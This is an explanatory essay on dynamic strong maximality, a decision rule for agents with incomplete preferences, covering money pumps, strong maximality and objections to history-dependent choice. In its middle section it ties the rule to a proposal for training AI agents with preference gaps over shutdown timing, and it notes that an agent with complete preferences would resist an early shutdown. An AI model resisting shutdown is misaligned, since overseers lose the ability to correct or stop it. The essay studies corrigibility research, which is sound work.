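# Dynamic strong maximality and how far it completes an agent's preferences under certainty

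## Incomplete preferences and the money pump they invite

Dynamic strong maximality is a rule for an agent that makes its choices one after another and does not rank all of its options against each other. The economist Sami Petersen introduced it in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The rule belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose given what it wants and believes. Most of that theory assumes that an agent can compare any two options, even if it judges them equally good. An old objection to dropping this assumption is that an agent with unranked options can make a series of choices that each look acceptable and still end up with a worse outcome than one it could have had. Petersen designed his rule to prevent this. It is harder to say whether an agent that follows the rule still has unranked options in any sense that matters.

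### Gaps and indifference

One relation is enough to define the rest. Write X ≽ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y; this is weak preference. Then:

- the agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not;
- it is indifferent between them, written X ∼ Y, when both hold;
- it has a preferential gap between them when neither holds.

Preferences are complete when, for every pair of options X and Y, at least one of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X holds, and incomplete otherwise. Completeness is one of the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account on which an agent assigns a number to each outcome and weights these numbers by probability.

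A gap and indifference are easy to tell apart in theory but not in behaviour, since in both cases the agent may pick either option. As Johan Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), one could relabel all of an orthodox agent's indifferences as gaps without changing what it does. So he adds a further distinguishing feature. A souring of an option is the same option made worse in one respect that the agent cares about, and a sweetening is the same option made better in one such respect. Any souring or sweetening of either option turns indifference into a preference, but at least some leave a gap in place.

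The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Kay, who is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. Neither is better for her than the other. This remains true if the holiday is extended to seven days, even though she prefers seven days to six. The original options were therefore not exactly equal, since if they had been, the extra day would have made the holiday better than the course. Call the seven-day holiday A+, the six-day one A, a five-day one A−, and the painting course B. Kay prefers A+ to A and A to A−, and, assuming the course is no better for her than even the five-day holiday, she has a gap between B and all three.

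The test relies on transitivity, which requires that X ≽ Z whenever X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z. Suppose Kay were indifferent between A and B. Then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ were also true, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts her preference for the longer holiday. She would therefore have to prefer A+ to B. Since she doesn't, she isn't indifferent between A and B.

The test can mislead if preferences are not transitive. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If A is one lump, A+ is three and B is two, the drinker's preferences fit the same pattern as Kay's, but the drinker is simply indifferent between cups that taste alike. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derived the exact rationality conditions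 under which arguments of this kind reveal incompleteness, and concluded that the arguments need not show any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

No single utility function can represent preferences like Kay's. Suppose u gives higher numbers to options she prefers and equal numbers to options between which she has no preference. Then u(A) = u(B) and u(A+) = u(B), so u(A+) = u(A). But she prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) must be greater than u(A). The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that the fault is in the representation, because such trios of preferences are common. For example, someone can lack a preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

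A set of rankings represents these preferences better than a single ranking does. If A+ stays above A, B can go in five places: above A+, level with A+, between the two, level with A, or below A. Each placement gives a complete ranking, which Petersen calls a completion of the original preferences. All five completions put A+ above A, but they differ in where they place B, and this difference represents the gap.

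He also explains why an observer should not settle for one of the five. An agent choosing among A+, A and B takes A+ or B, never A, so an observer might conclude that it is indifferent between A+ and B. The observer can check this by offering A+, B and B+, a sweetened version of B. If the agent were indifferent between A+ and B, it would prefer B+ to both and take it every time, whereas an agent with a gap may still take A+.

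Doubts about completeness are nearly as old as the axiom. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann developed a version of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theory that does not assume completeness. He thought the axiom was false as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists the statistician Leonard Savage and the economists Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler among those who reject completeness as a requirement of rationality. It adds that a comparison may stay unresolved, for example, because the options are indistinct or working out the answer takes too long.

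Gustafsson counts such a case as a gap only if the agent compares the options and still ranks neither at least as high as the other. On his view, a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so merely not having made the comparison does not create a gap. More thinking time will not remove a gap in this stricter sense.

### Trees, plans and certainty

A gap between two options does no harm in a single choice, because the agent prefers neither option to the other. It can cause trouble only in a sequence of choices, which decision theorists represent as a decision tree. A tree has nodes where the agent chooses, sometimes nodes where the next step depends on chance, and end points that represent the final outcomes. The agent's preferences are over those outcomes and stay the same throughout.

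A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent can reach by following it. Under certainty, the tree has no chance nodes and the agent knows its whole structure, so each plan leads to one known outcome. Picking a plan is therefore much like picking an outcome, except that several plans may lead to the same outcome.

The souring example is the tree that causes most of the difficulty. At the first node, the agent can take A and stop, or go on to a second node, where it chooses between A− and B. It therefore has three plans: take A, go on and take A−, or go on and take B. The second plan is plainly worse than the first, since the agent prefers A to A−, but an agent that doesn't compare the plans at the start can still end up with A−.

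### How the souring example works as a money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for nothing. In Gustafsson's introductory example, an academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays more, prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that because it is more prestigious, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A dean charges $20 for each swap. Because these preferences are cyclic, the academic is willing to make all three swaps, and ends up with the original contract and $60 poorer. An agent who looks ahead can avoid this simple version, but Gustafsson constructs others that exploit even agents with foresight.

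Incomplete preferences need not contain a cycle, and the souring example works without one. Suppose the agent is myopic, meaning that it considers only the choice in front of it. It holds A, and at the first node it can swap A for B. It does not prefer A to B, so its preferences permit the swap, and it accepts. At the second node it can swap B for A−. It does not prefer B to A−, so it may swap again. If it does, it ends up with A−, which is strictly worse than the A it started with, even though it never gave up something it preferred to what it got.

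An agent that was indifferent between A and B would avoid the money pump. It would consider B as good as A and A better than A−, so it would prefer B to A− and refuse the second swap. The money pump depends on a preferential gap between A and B, which, unlike indifference, remains when A is made slightly worse.

The philosopher John Broome found the same structure in the story of Abraham, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. God commands Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. If obeying God and saving Isaac are values too different to weigh against each other, Abraham may reasonably set out and then, at the foot of the mountain, just as reasonably turn back. But turning back is worse than staying at home, because by then he has badly damaged the trust between father and son. Staying at home is A, turning back is A−, and the sacrifice is B.

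Abraham's preferences did not require him to turn back, so he could have gone through with the sacrifice. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing when rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. The dean's scheme is forcing against a myopic victim. The souring example is non-forcing because the agent's preferences permit the loss but also permit the agent to end with B. This makes it a poor way to make money, since the exploiter may only have traded B for A, which need not be in the exploiter's interest.

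How much a non-forcing pump matters depends on the standard an agent is held to, and Petersen distinguishes two. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences permit doing so, so that it never ends with an outcome strictly worse than one that was available. The souring example tests for the loss, and the sweetening example tests for the missed gain. In the sweetening example, the agent can take A or go on to a choice between A+ and B. An agent that takes A at once has violated no preference between A and B, but it has passed up A+. Petersen asks for opportunism, which is the right standard if the worry is that agents do badly by their own preferences, whether or not anyone profits.

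The usual way to look ahead is backward induction, in which the agent predicts what it would choose at the last node and uses that prediction to choose at the node before. In the souring example, the agent cannot predict its last choice, because A− and B are both allowed. Gustafsson argues that the agent should then be cautious and stop at A, because going on might end in A−, which is worse than A, and cannot end in anything better than A.

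Caution defeats the souring example, but it walks into a longer trap. Add a souring of A−, called A−−, and a souring of B, called B−, and let the agent have a gap between every version of A and every version of B. It starts with A and meets up to four offers in turn:

1. Take A−, or refuse and go on.
2. Take A−−, or refuse and go on.
3. Take B, or refuse and go on.
4. Take B−, or refuse and keep A.

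The argument works backward from the fourth offer, where there is a gap between B− and A, so the agent might choose either. At the third offer, refusing risks B− and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so a cautious agent takes B. The second offer is then in effect a choice between A−− and B. There is a gap between these too, so the agent might again choose either. At the first offer, refusing risks A−− and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A−. The cautious agent therefore takes A−, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer. This pump is forcing, and Gustafsson concludes from it that rationality requires complete preferences.

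Gustafsson's argument relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability: what it is rational to choose at a node depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. If the principle holds, an agent at the second node of the souring example cannot count the lost A against A−. He defends this by treating A as a sunk cost. Petersen's rule violates separability because it lets options that the agent has passed up affect what it may choose now.

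### Does protection close the gap?

At the second node, the agent remembers that it passed up A, so it excludes A−, which is worse than A, and takes B. This protects it from the loss. But the agent is supposed to have no preference between A− and B, and here it always takes B, just as it would if it preferred B.

The agent seems to face a dilemma. If it treats its preference gap as permission to pick either option, it may end up with A−. If it guards against A−, it acts, at least at that node, as though it had closed the gap. Petersen's Trammelling Concern is the general worry that, over enough choices or varied enough ones, an agent following his rule might come to behave as though its preferences were complete. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, which was to make incomplete preferences safe to keep. However, if A had not come up earlier and the same agent were offered A− and B,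 it could still take either. People dispute which of these facts should count, partly because they disagree about what "completing" a preference means.

The question matters in practice because of a proposal for keeping artificial agents from resisting shutdown. Thornley wants to train agents that have preferences between courses of events in which shutdown comes at the same time, but lack a preference whenever it comes at different times. The preferences would make the agent useful, while the gaps would leave it unwilling to give up anything to hasten or delay shutdown.

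Complete preferences cannot do this reliably. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between an early and a late shutdown, the slightest improvement to the late one gives it a reason to resist the early one. Thornley therefore needs very robust gaps. His own gap between pistachio and mint survives the chocolate chips but would not survive raisins in the mint, whereas the agent's lack of preference about the timing of shutdown has to survive every improvement and worsening, however large. If the agent closed its gaps to protect itself from money pumps, the proposal would no longer work. Thornley answers that an agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, and that whether philosophers find this rational matters little to someone building an agent.

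Petersen wrote his 2023 article with this proposal in mind and published it on the forum LessWrong. He was a scholar that summer in SERI MATS, a training programme for research on AI alignment. Two other alignment writers, John Wentworth and David Lorell, had argued that preferential gaps lead agents to follow strictly dominated strategies, meaning plans that are worse than another available plan. Petersen set out to show that this is false. He and Eric Chen also wrote a section on whether the rule completes an agent's preferences when the agent knows its decision tree or has beliefs about it. That section relies more on conceptual argument than on theorems.

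The philosophy directory PhilPeople lists a later article, "Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom", as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. In it, Petersen argues that Aumann's rejection of completeness can conflict with the common view that a rational agent's choices should be consistent over time, even in mundane problems where nobody's preferences change. He characterises the most permissive choice rule of its kind for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive. The forum article mostly assumes only that no circle of weak preferences contains a strict one, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

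## The choice rule and its use of past options

Petersen's rule combines strong maximality, a rule for single choices, with a clause about past options. The philosopher Richard Bradley proposed strong maximality, a stricter version of an older rule called maximality, in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Petersen applied strong maximality to whole plans and added the clause, which keeps an agent from ending with A− in the souring example.

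### Maximality

A choice rule takes a set of available options and returns the permissible ones, which are those the agent may pick. If only one option is permissible, it is mandatory. If several are permissible, the rule does not determine which one the agent picks. Bradley observes that if someone takes a banana when an apple is also available, one may infer that her preferences allow the banana, but they may have allowed the apple too.

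The usual rule in economics is optimality, under which an option is permissible if the agent likes it at least as much as every other available option. This rule works badly when the agent's preferences have gaps. Kay likes neither the six-day holiday nor the painting course at least as much as the other, so under optimality neither is permissible. Bradley grants that there may be situations in which no choice is permissible, but he doesn't think that being unable to compare options is enough to create one. Normally an agent who cannot compare two options may take either.

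Maximality gives that result. An option X in a set S is maximal if S contains no option Y with Y ≻ X. When Kay chooses among A+, A and B, she may take A+ or B but not A, because she prefers A+ to A. When she chooses between A and B alone, she may take either. If preferences are complete, maximality and optimality select the same options, because an agent who prefers nothing to X then likes X at least as much as every other option.

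Philosophers commonly accept that maximality is enough for permission, meaning that an agent may choose X if it prefers no other available option to X. Petersen's rule departs from this principle in some single choices, when preferences are not transitive, and, much more importantly, at the later nodes of a decision tree.

### Suzumura consistency

Bradley thinks that transitivity asks too much of an agent with incomplete preferences, because it turns two comparisons that the agent has made into a third that the agent may have no basis for making. His example is a teacher who has only a range of scores for each student in each subject:

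| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap, and otherwise ranks one above the other in that subject. She places Ann above Bob overall, because Ann is clearly better at maths and level with him in English. Bob and Carol are each clearly better in one subject, so she ranks them as equals. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and she leaves them unranked.

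X stands for Carol, Y for Bob and Z for Ann. Then X ∼ Y and Z ≻ Y, but neither Z ≽ X nor X ≽ Z. Transitivity would require Z ≽ X, because Z ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. In Bradley's view, the teacher may conclude that Z ≽ X, but she isn't rationally required to.

The point against transitivity holds even if the teacher switches her two verdicts, as perhaps she should. Gaps usually arise between options that are better in different respects, as Kay's do. This describes Bob and Carol, while Ann and Carol look more like equals. If she treats Ann and Carol as equals and Bob and Carol as unranked, she holds that Carol ≽ Ann and Ann ≽ Bob. Transitivity would then require Carol ≽ Bob, which she does not accept either.

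In place of transitivity Bradley puts a condition that the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed in 1976. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. In symbols, whenever

X₁ ≽ X₂, X₂ ≽ X₃, …, Xₙ₋₁ ≽ Xₙ,

it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁. Unlike transitivity, this never obliges an agent to make a comparison. It only excludes certain combinations of comparisons.

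The teacher's ranking passes the test. The chain from Ann through Bob to Carol would be a problem only if she ranked Carol strictly above Ann, and she doesn't. The academic who pays the dean for three swaps fails because the three strict preferences behind them form a circle. The coffee drinker also fails, since they find one lump of sugar as good as two, and two as good as three, but prefer three to one. The drinker has no real gap, so excluding such preferences counts in the condition's favour.

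Bradley, following earlier work by Suzumura and Walter Bossert, gives two more reasons for thinking this is the right condition. First, an agent's preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking, called a completion, exactly when they are Suzumura consistent. Second, Suzumura-consistent preferences that are complete are also transitive, so the condition is weaker than transitivity only for agents whose preferences are incomplete.

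The number of completions can vary widely. Kay's preferences over A+, A and B have five completions. The teacher's preferences have only one, because any completion must keep Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol, which puts Ann above Carol.

### Strong maximality

Suppose the teacher has one prize to give. Maximality rules out Bob, because she ranks Ann above him, but permits Ann and Carol. This is odd, because the teacher is indifferent between Bob and Carol. Bradley holds that if choice is based on preference and an agent is indifferent between two available options, either both are permissible or neither is. Maximality can violate this when preferences are not transitive.

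Strong maximality repairs the fault by a process of elimination. For a set of options S:

- let E₀ contain every option in S to which the agent strictly prefers some other option in S;
- let E₁ contain every option in S that the agent finds indifferent to some member of E₀;
- form E₂ from E₁ in the same way, then E₃ from E₂, and so on.

An option is strongly maximal if it is in none of these sets. When S is finite, the agent can stop as soon as a round removes nothing new.

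In the teacher's case, the rule eliminates Bob in the first round because the teacher prefers Ann to him. It eliminates Carol in the second round because the teacher is indifferent between her and Bob. The teacher is not indifferent between Ann and either of the others, so Ann gets the prize. If the class contained only Ann and Carol, or only Bob and Carol, the teacher could choose either student.

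In Bradley's other formulation of the rule, an option X is impermissible if a chain of indifferences connects it to some available Y and the agent strictly prefers an available Z to Y. He considers the objection that this tacitly reintroduces the transitivity of indifference, and replies that an agent can carry out the elimination procedure using only the comparisons it has actually made. This reply is not wholly convincing, because both formulations exclude exactly the same options.

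The complaint has some merit. If a chain of indifferences leads from X to Y and the agent prefers Z to Y, then every completion of its preferences puts Z above X. The agent has not ranked X and Z, but whenever Y is also available, strong maximality makes it choose as if it preferred Z to X. So when preferences are not transitive, some gaps have no effect on some choices, even when the agent chooses only once.

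The rule has another drawback. Giving Carol the prize is permissible when the only other candidate is Ann, or when it is Bob, but not when both are candidates. Bob's presence therefore rules Carol out even though he is not going to get the prize. Bradley shows that strong maximality avoids such cases only if the agent always prefers Z to X when it prefers Z to Y and is indifferent between Y and X, an inference the teacher declines to make.

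Bradley proves that, for a finite set of alternatives, strong maximality leaves at least one permissible option in every choice if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent. The coffee drinker's preferences are not, and strong maximality can leave no option. Offered one, two or three lumps, the drinker eliminates one lump because three are better, then two because they taste like one, and then three because they taste like two. Maximality would have left two and three. To guarantee a permissible option, it requires only that no cycle consist entirely of strict preferences.

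If preferences are transitive, strong maximality reduces to maximality. Suppose the elimination procedure removes X. Then X is connected by a chain of indifferences to some Y, and there is a Z with Z ≻ Y. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between X and Y, so Z ≽ Y and Y ≽ X give Z ≽ X. If X ≽ Z were also true, then Y ≽ X and X ≽ Z would give Y ≽ Z, which contradicts Z ≻ Y. Hence Z ≻ X, so X is not maximal. The first round therefore removes X, and later rounds remove nothing more.

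The preferences among A+, A, A− and B are transitive, so in the souring and sweetening examples "strongly maximal" just means "maximal". The same holds for the agents in Petersen's later article on PhilPeople, whose preferences are also transitive.

### From options to plans

Under certainty each plan leads to one known outcome, so an agent can compare plans by comparing their outcomes. Clause (a) of dynamic strong maximality applies Bradley's rule to plans, so a plan is permissible at a node only if it is strongly maximal among the plans available there.

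In the sweetening example, the agent needs only this clause. At the first node, its plans lead to A, A+ and B. It prefers A+ to A, so it is not allowed to take A and must go on to the second node, where it may take A+ or B.

The souring example begins just as well. The plans lead to A, A− and B, and the agent excludes the plan that leads to A−. It may stop at A or go on with the intention of taking B. If it goes on, it has only A− and B at the second node. It prefers neither to the other, so clause (a) permits both, even though the agent excluded A− one step earlier and its preferences haven't changed.

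This happens because moving through a tree can only shorten the list of available plans. As Bradley notes, choice under maximality or strong maximality satisfies Set Contraction, which means that an option permissible in a set stays permissible in any smaller set that contains it. But an impermissible option can become permissible when the agent loses a better option, and in the souring example the agent's own choice removes the better option.

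Clause (b) deals with this problem. In the summary of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the agent picks an available plan that is acceptable at the time of choosing and "wasn't previously strictly dominated by any other such plan". This wording can be read in two ways, depending on which plans count as "such".

On a narrow reading, they are plans that are still available and acceptable now. At the second node of the souring example, the agent then compares A− only with B. It never preferred B to A−, so it may take A−, and the rule fails in the case Petersen designed it for. Under certainty, the clause would never exclude a plan that clause (a) allows. The agent's preferences stay the same, so if it preferred one available plan to another earlier, it still does, and clause (a) already excludes the worse plan.

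On a wide reading, the comparison includes every plan that was available earlier, even if the agent can no longer carry it out. Stopping at A was available at the first node, and the agent prefers A to A−. This rules out A− at the second node, so the agent must take B.

Petersen's other statements fit only the wide reading. He says that an agent following the rule can reach all and only the end points that were strongly maximal at the outset, and A− was not one of them. He also discusses a tree with the structure of the souring example, and remarks that one could tell before the agent set off that it would not choose the inferior option. On the wide reading, a plan p is permissible at a node n if and only if:

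- (a) p is strongly maximal among the plans available at n; and
- (b) there is no earlier node on the path to n at which the agent had an available plan q with q ≻ p.

The letters p and q stand for the outcomes the plans lead to. Clause (b) has no effect at the first node, because no node comes before it. At later nodes it guarantees opportunism almost by definition, as long as clauses (a) and (b) always leave the agent something to choose.

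Preferences that are not transitive create a complication. Suppose the teacher decides about the prize in two stages. She can give it to Ann or Bob at once, or go on and choose between Carol and David, a new student without any scores whom she cannot compare with anyone. At the start, strong maximality excludes Bob and then Carol, which leaves Ann and David. The teacher goes on, intending to choose David. At the second stage, Carol satisfies clause (a) because she and David are unranked, and clause (b) because the teacher does not strictly prefer anybody to her. The teacher may therefore give the prize to Carol, whom she excluded at the start.

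This is harmless by the standard of opportunism, because nobody was strictly better than Carol. But it conflicts with Petersen's result about reachable end points. For that result to hold in general, clause (b) has to exclude every plan that the elimination procedure removed at an earlier node, including those it removed only because of an indifference. Petersen's looser gloss, on which no such plan was previously "more choiceworthy", allows this. With transitive preferences the two versions agree, because the procedure then removes only plans that are strictly worse than another.

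Petersen describes clause (b) as a partial tie-breaker. It applies only among plans that clause (a) permits, so it never makes an agent choose an option when it prefers another available one. For example, at the second node the agent takes B instead of A−, but it does not prefer A− to B. The description is fair as long as "tie" covers preferential gaps as well as indifference.

### Thornley's Caprice Rule

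Thornley has proposed a policy with the same purpose as clause (b). Under this policy, an agent that has turned down an option X should not later choose any option that it strictly disprefers to X. This blocks A− in the souring example, where the agent turns down A by going on.

By itself, this policy depends only on past options, so it does not help in the sweetening example. At the first node the agent has not turned anything down, so the policy allows it to take A and lose the chance of A+. To avoid the missed gain, the agent has to look ahead, and clause (a) requires this by having it compare whole plans.

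The Caprice Rule, as Thornley has defended it in debate, applies to both past and future options. An agent following the rule does not choose an outcome when it knows it can get one it prefers. In the sweetening example, it will not choose A if it knows it can get A+ later, but it may choose at random between A+ and B. One objection to the rule is that the agent has to know in advance which trades others will offer it, but under certainty it does know. Dynamic strong maximality depends on the same knowledge, and Petersen has a separate version of it for decision trees that grow as the agent discovers new choices.

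After the first node, the backward-looking policy and clause (b) nearly coincide. Suppose an agent with transitive preferences is considering a plan p and once had a better plan q available. If q is still available, clause (a) excludes p. If it is not, the agent gave q up earlier, which is the case the policy covers.

They can differ over what counts as turning an option down. Suppose going left in a tree leads to a choice between A and some option C, and going right leads to a choice between A− and B. An agent that goes right has passed up A without ever being offered A directly, so whether it has turned A down is debatable. Under clause (b) the case is clear, because going left and taking A was an available plan. Petersen's formulation has the advantage of not depending on how the offers are arranged.

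### The objection to history-dependent choice

All these rules let the agent's past affect what it may do now. Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability excludes this, and against clause (b) it yields a short argument:

1. What an agent may rationally choose at a node depends only on the parts of the tree that it can still reach.
2. At the second node of the souring example, the agent can reach A− and B and nothing else, exactly as if it faced a single choice between them.
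3. In a single choice between A− and B the agent may take either, because it has a gap between them.
4. Therefore it may take A− at the second node.

Premise 2 only describes the tree. Premise 3 follows from both maximality and strong maximality, and an agent for which it was false would not have the gap. Anyone who wants to keep clause (b) as a requirement of rationality therefore has to reject premise 1.

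Gustafsson points out that A is a sunk cost. A defender of separability can add that if losing A matters to the agent, the loss belongs in the description of the outcome. Suppose Kay passes up the six-day holiday and would then spend a five-day one brooding about the missing day. For her, five days after giving up six is a different outcome from just five days, and she may well prefer the painting course to it. If so, she will choose the course because of her preferences about what lies ahead, and she does not need clause (b). If she would not brood, it is hard to see why the six days she can no longer have should stop her from taking the five.

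The story of Abraham makes the objection more vivid. Once he sets out for the mountain, he has passed up staying at home, which he prefers to turning back. By clause (b) he may no longer turn back, so he has to go through with the sacrifice. This will seem wrong to most readers, especially since another father with the same preferences, who reached the same mountain without ever having had the chance to stay at home, would be free to take his son home.

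Some of that reaction probably comes from doubts about the gap. Many readers think that Abraham ought to prefer saving Isaac to sacrificing him, even if saving him damages the trust. If he did, he would prefer staying at home to turning back, and turning back to the sacrifice, so the rule would require him to stay at home. The rule requires the sacrifice only if he has no preference between killing his son and taking him home, and has set out when he could have stayed. Kay's case is a better test because it raises no such doubts. The verdict there is also much milder, since the rule requires only that she paint once she has given up six days at the beach.

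A more direct reply is that clause (b) does not lead to the usual sunk-cost mistake. Someone who sits through a bad play because the ticket was expensive would rather leave, but lets money already spent override what she wants now. When the agent in the souring example takes B, it overrides no preference, because it does not prefer A− to B. B is permissible by Premise 3 itself, so a defender of separability cannot point to any irrational choice the agent makes. The only disagreement is over whether choosing A− would have been irrational.

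So the objection may show that rationality does not require an agent to follow Petersen's rule, but it does not show that following the rule is irrational, at least in the souring example. An agent could adopt clause (b) as a habit for breaking ties without ever violating separability.

In Gustafsson's longer trap, the agent starts with A and is offered A−, A−−, B and B− in turn. The trap seems harder to escape in this way, because caution forces the agent to accept the first offer. Under Petersen's rule, the plans that lead to A and to B are permissible at the start, so the agent refuses A− and A−−. It may then take B at the third offer. If it refuses B, it may not take B− at the fourth offer, because it has already passed up B, so it keeps A.

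Each of these choices is also acceptable when judged only by what the agent can still reach. The reason for taking B at the third offer was the risk of ending with B−. An agent that knows it will keep A at the last step doesn't face that risk, and it has a gap between A and B, so it may continue to the last step. At the two earlier offers, refusing leads to A or B, and the agent prefers neither A− nor A−− to either. The trap depends on the agent being unable to predict its final choice.

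The dispute depends on what an agent may know about itself. Backward induction assumes only that the agent will choose rationally later. If rationality permits both B− and A at the fourth offer, this assumption does not settle which the agent will take. An agent that knows its own policy for such cases can predict more. Gustafsson's conclusion that rationality requires complete preferences follows only if agents lack this knowledge or may not rely on it, and separability alone does not establish this.

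The idea that a choice can depend on branches the agent has left behind is older than Petersen's rule. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed it in 1990 as resolute choice, in which an agent settles on a plan at the start and carries it out. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that this approach is appealing because an agent can depart from maximising expected utility and still avoid dominated choices, as long as it keeps to its plan. According to the paper, the fundamental problem is whether such resolve is psychologically feasible. In the version Petersen takes from David Gauthier, a resolute agent may have to choose at a later node against the preferences it has there.

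To make resolve more feasible, *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* treats the agent at each node as a separate self. Each self has a criterion of choice that ignores everything outside its own part of the tree, but it may be willing to cooperate with the others, either by committing itself to rule out certain decisions or by obeying the recommendations of earlier selves up to a point. Clause (b) amounts to a commitment to rule out a decision, and it is easy to keep because the self at the second node rules out A−, which it does not prefer to B anyway. Feasibility is therefore much less of a worry here than for an agent that must act against its preferences.

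Any cooperation of this sort makes choices harder to compute. Dynamic programming relies on separability to solve a decision tree backward from the end, one part at a time. If later choices depend on branches the agent did not take, the method can at best help find the solution. Under certainty this is not a serious drawback for Petersen's rule, at least if the tree is small enough to survey. An agent with transitive preferences can list the outcomes at the start, cross out any that are worse than another, and then choose only options that lead to one of the rest.

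That procedure also suggests how a defender of the rule might reject premise 1 outright. On this view, the agent chooses among plans, and the relevant plans are those it had at the start. The second node is a stage in carrying out a plan, so an agent that takes A− there has carried out a plan that was worse than another from the beginning. The defender can still hold that maximality is enough for permission, by applying that principle to the plans available at the start. The same question about which plans to compare arises for regret minimisation, because regret depends on the alternatives the agent measures its choice against, and some of its original plans will no longer be feasible. The agent's preferences alone don't determine whether those plans should count. Separability is natural if the aim is to judge each decision as it comes, but if the aim is to judge how well the agent does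 over the whole tree by its own preferences, A belongs in the comparison, since the agent could have had it.

Thornley replied in 2025 that a designer needs only an agent able to keep to a plan. This does not answer Gustafsson, whose claim is about what rationality requires, but it changes what a critic of the design has to show. The critic must show either that training cannot produce an agent that takes past options into account, or that such an agent would not stay that way. Separability by itself supports neither claim. An agent that came to accept separability would regard A− as permissible at the second node and might take it, but it would have no positive reason to take A− over B.

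## Why the rule avoids money pumps when the whole tree is known

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains four propositions about agents that face a finite decision tree and know all of it. Propositions 2 and 5 establish that an agent following dynamic strong maximality (DSM) never ends with an outcome strictly worse than one it could have had. Propositions 1 and 4 show how far agents are safe when they use strong maximality without the clause about past options.

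### What consistent preferences guarantee by themselves

By Proposition 1, no forcing money pump works on a myopic agent that has Suzumura consistent preferences and applies strong maximality to each choice.

The proof is short when a trader offers one swap at a time. Suppose the agent starts with X₀ and the trader offers X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ in turn. A swap is forced only if the new item is the agent's only permissible option, and in a choice between two items this requires the agent to strictly prefer the new one. Forcing every swap therefore requires X₁ ≻ X₀, X₂ ≻ X₁, and so on up to Xₙ ≻ Xₙ₋₁. For the series to be a sure loss, the agent must also prefer X₀ to Xₙ. Its preferences would then form a cycle, as the academic's do in the dean's scheme, and Suzumura consistency excludes such cycles.

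The trader may also offer several items at once, and strong maximality can then force the agent to switch to an option it does not prefer to the one it holds. Suppose the teacher who prefers Ann to Bob and is indifferent between Bob and Carol has provisionally given her prize to Carol. If she may now move it to Ann or Bob, she has to give it to Ann, although she has never ranked Ann against Carol. But a chain of comparisons still runs down from Ann to Carol, because Ann ≻ Bob and Bob ∼ Carol.

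The rule eliminates an option only if indifferences connect it to one that the agent likes strictly less than another available option. When a move is forced, following these links upward through a finite set eventually leads to the one option that survives. A series of forced moves therefore produces a chain of weak preferences, at least one of them strict, from the last item back to the first. If the agent also preferred the first item to the last, the chain would form a cycle that Suzumura consistency forbids.

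This guarantee is weak because it no longer holds once any step of the pump leaves the agent two permissible options. Suppose a myopic agent tosses a fair coin in such cases. In the souring example, it accepts B with probability one half and then A− with probability one half, so it ends with A− a quarter of the time. If the trader can instead repeat the offers, with up to five of B and then up to five of A−, the agent ends with A− about 94 per cent of the time. This does not contradict Proposition 1, since the agent was free to refuse every offer.

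Petersen assumes myopia to show that the agent can avoid forcing pumps without knowing the future. Foresight can even make things worse. In Gustafsson's longer trap, a cautious agent that looks ahead takes A− at the first offer, while a myopic agent refuses it because it compares A− only with the A it holds. The myopic agent may still do badly later by turning down B and then accepting B−, but nothing forces it to. Looking ahead helps only if the agent also has a good way to choose when its preferences leave several options open.

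### Three ways of choosing over time

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should use its knowledge of later choices, so Petersen considers three approaches separately. They are easiest to tell apart when preferences change. Suppose Kay would most like to go to a party, drink one glass of wine and leave. Her second choice is to stay at home, and her last is to stay at the party until late. She knows that after one glass she will want to stay late.

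- **Naive choice:** the agent picks the plan that looks best now and takes its first step, without asking whether it will still want to follow the plan later. At the next node it plans again. Naive Kay goes to the party and stays late.
- **Sophisticated choice:** the agent predicts what it will choose later and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. Sophisticated Kay stays at home.
- **Resolute choice:** the agent picks the best plan on the assumption that it will carry it out, and then does so. Resolute Kay drinks one glass and leaves.

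Sophisticated choice is the standard approach. Economists also call it consistent planning, a term that goes back to Robert Strotz. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) treats it as backward induction with a rule for breaking ties. Resolute choice resembles an informal idea in writing on AI alignment called updatelessness.

Unlike Kay, whose preferences change during the evening, Petersen's agents have fixed preferences. If these were also complete and transitive, all three approaches would lead to equally good outcomes. A naive agent might switch plans partway through, but only to one whose outcome it liked just as much.

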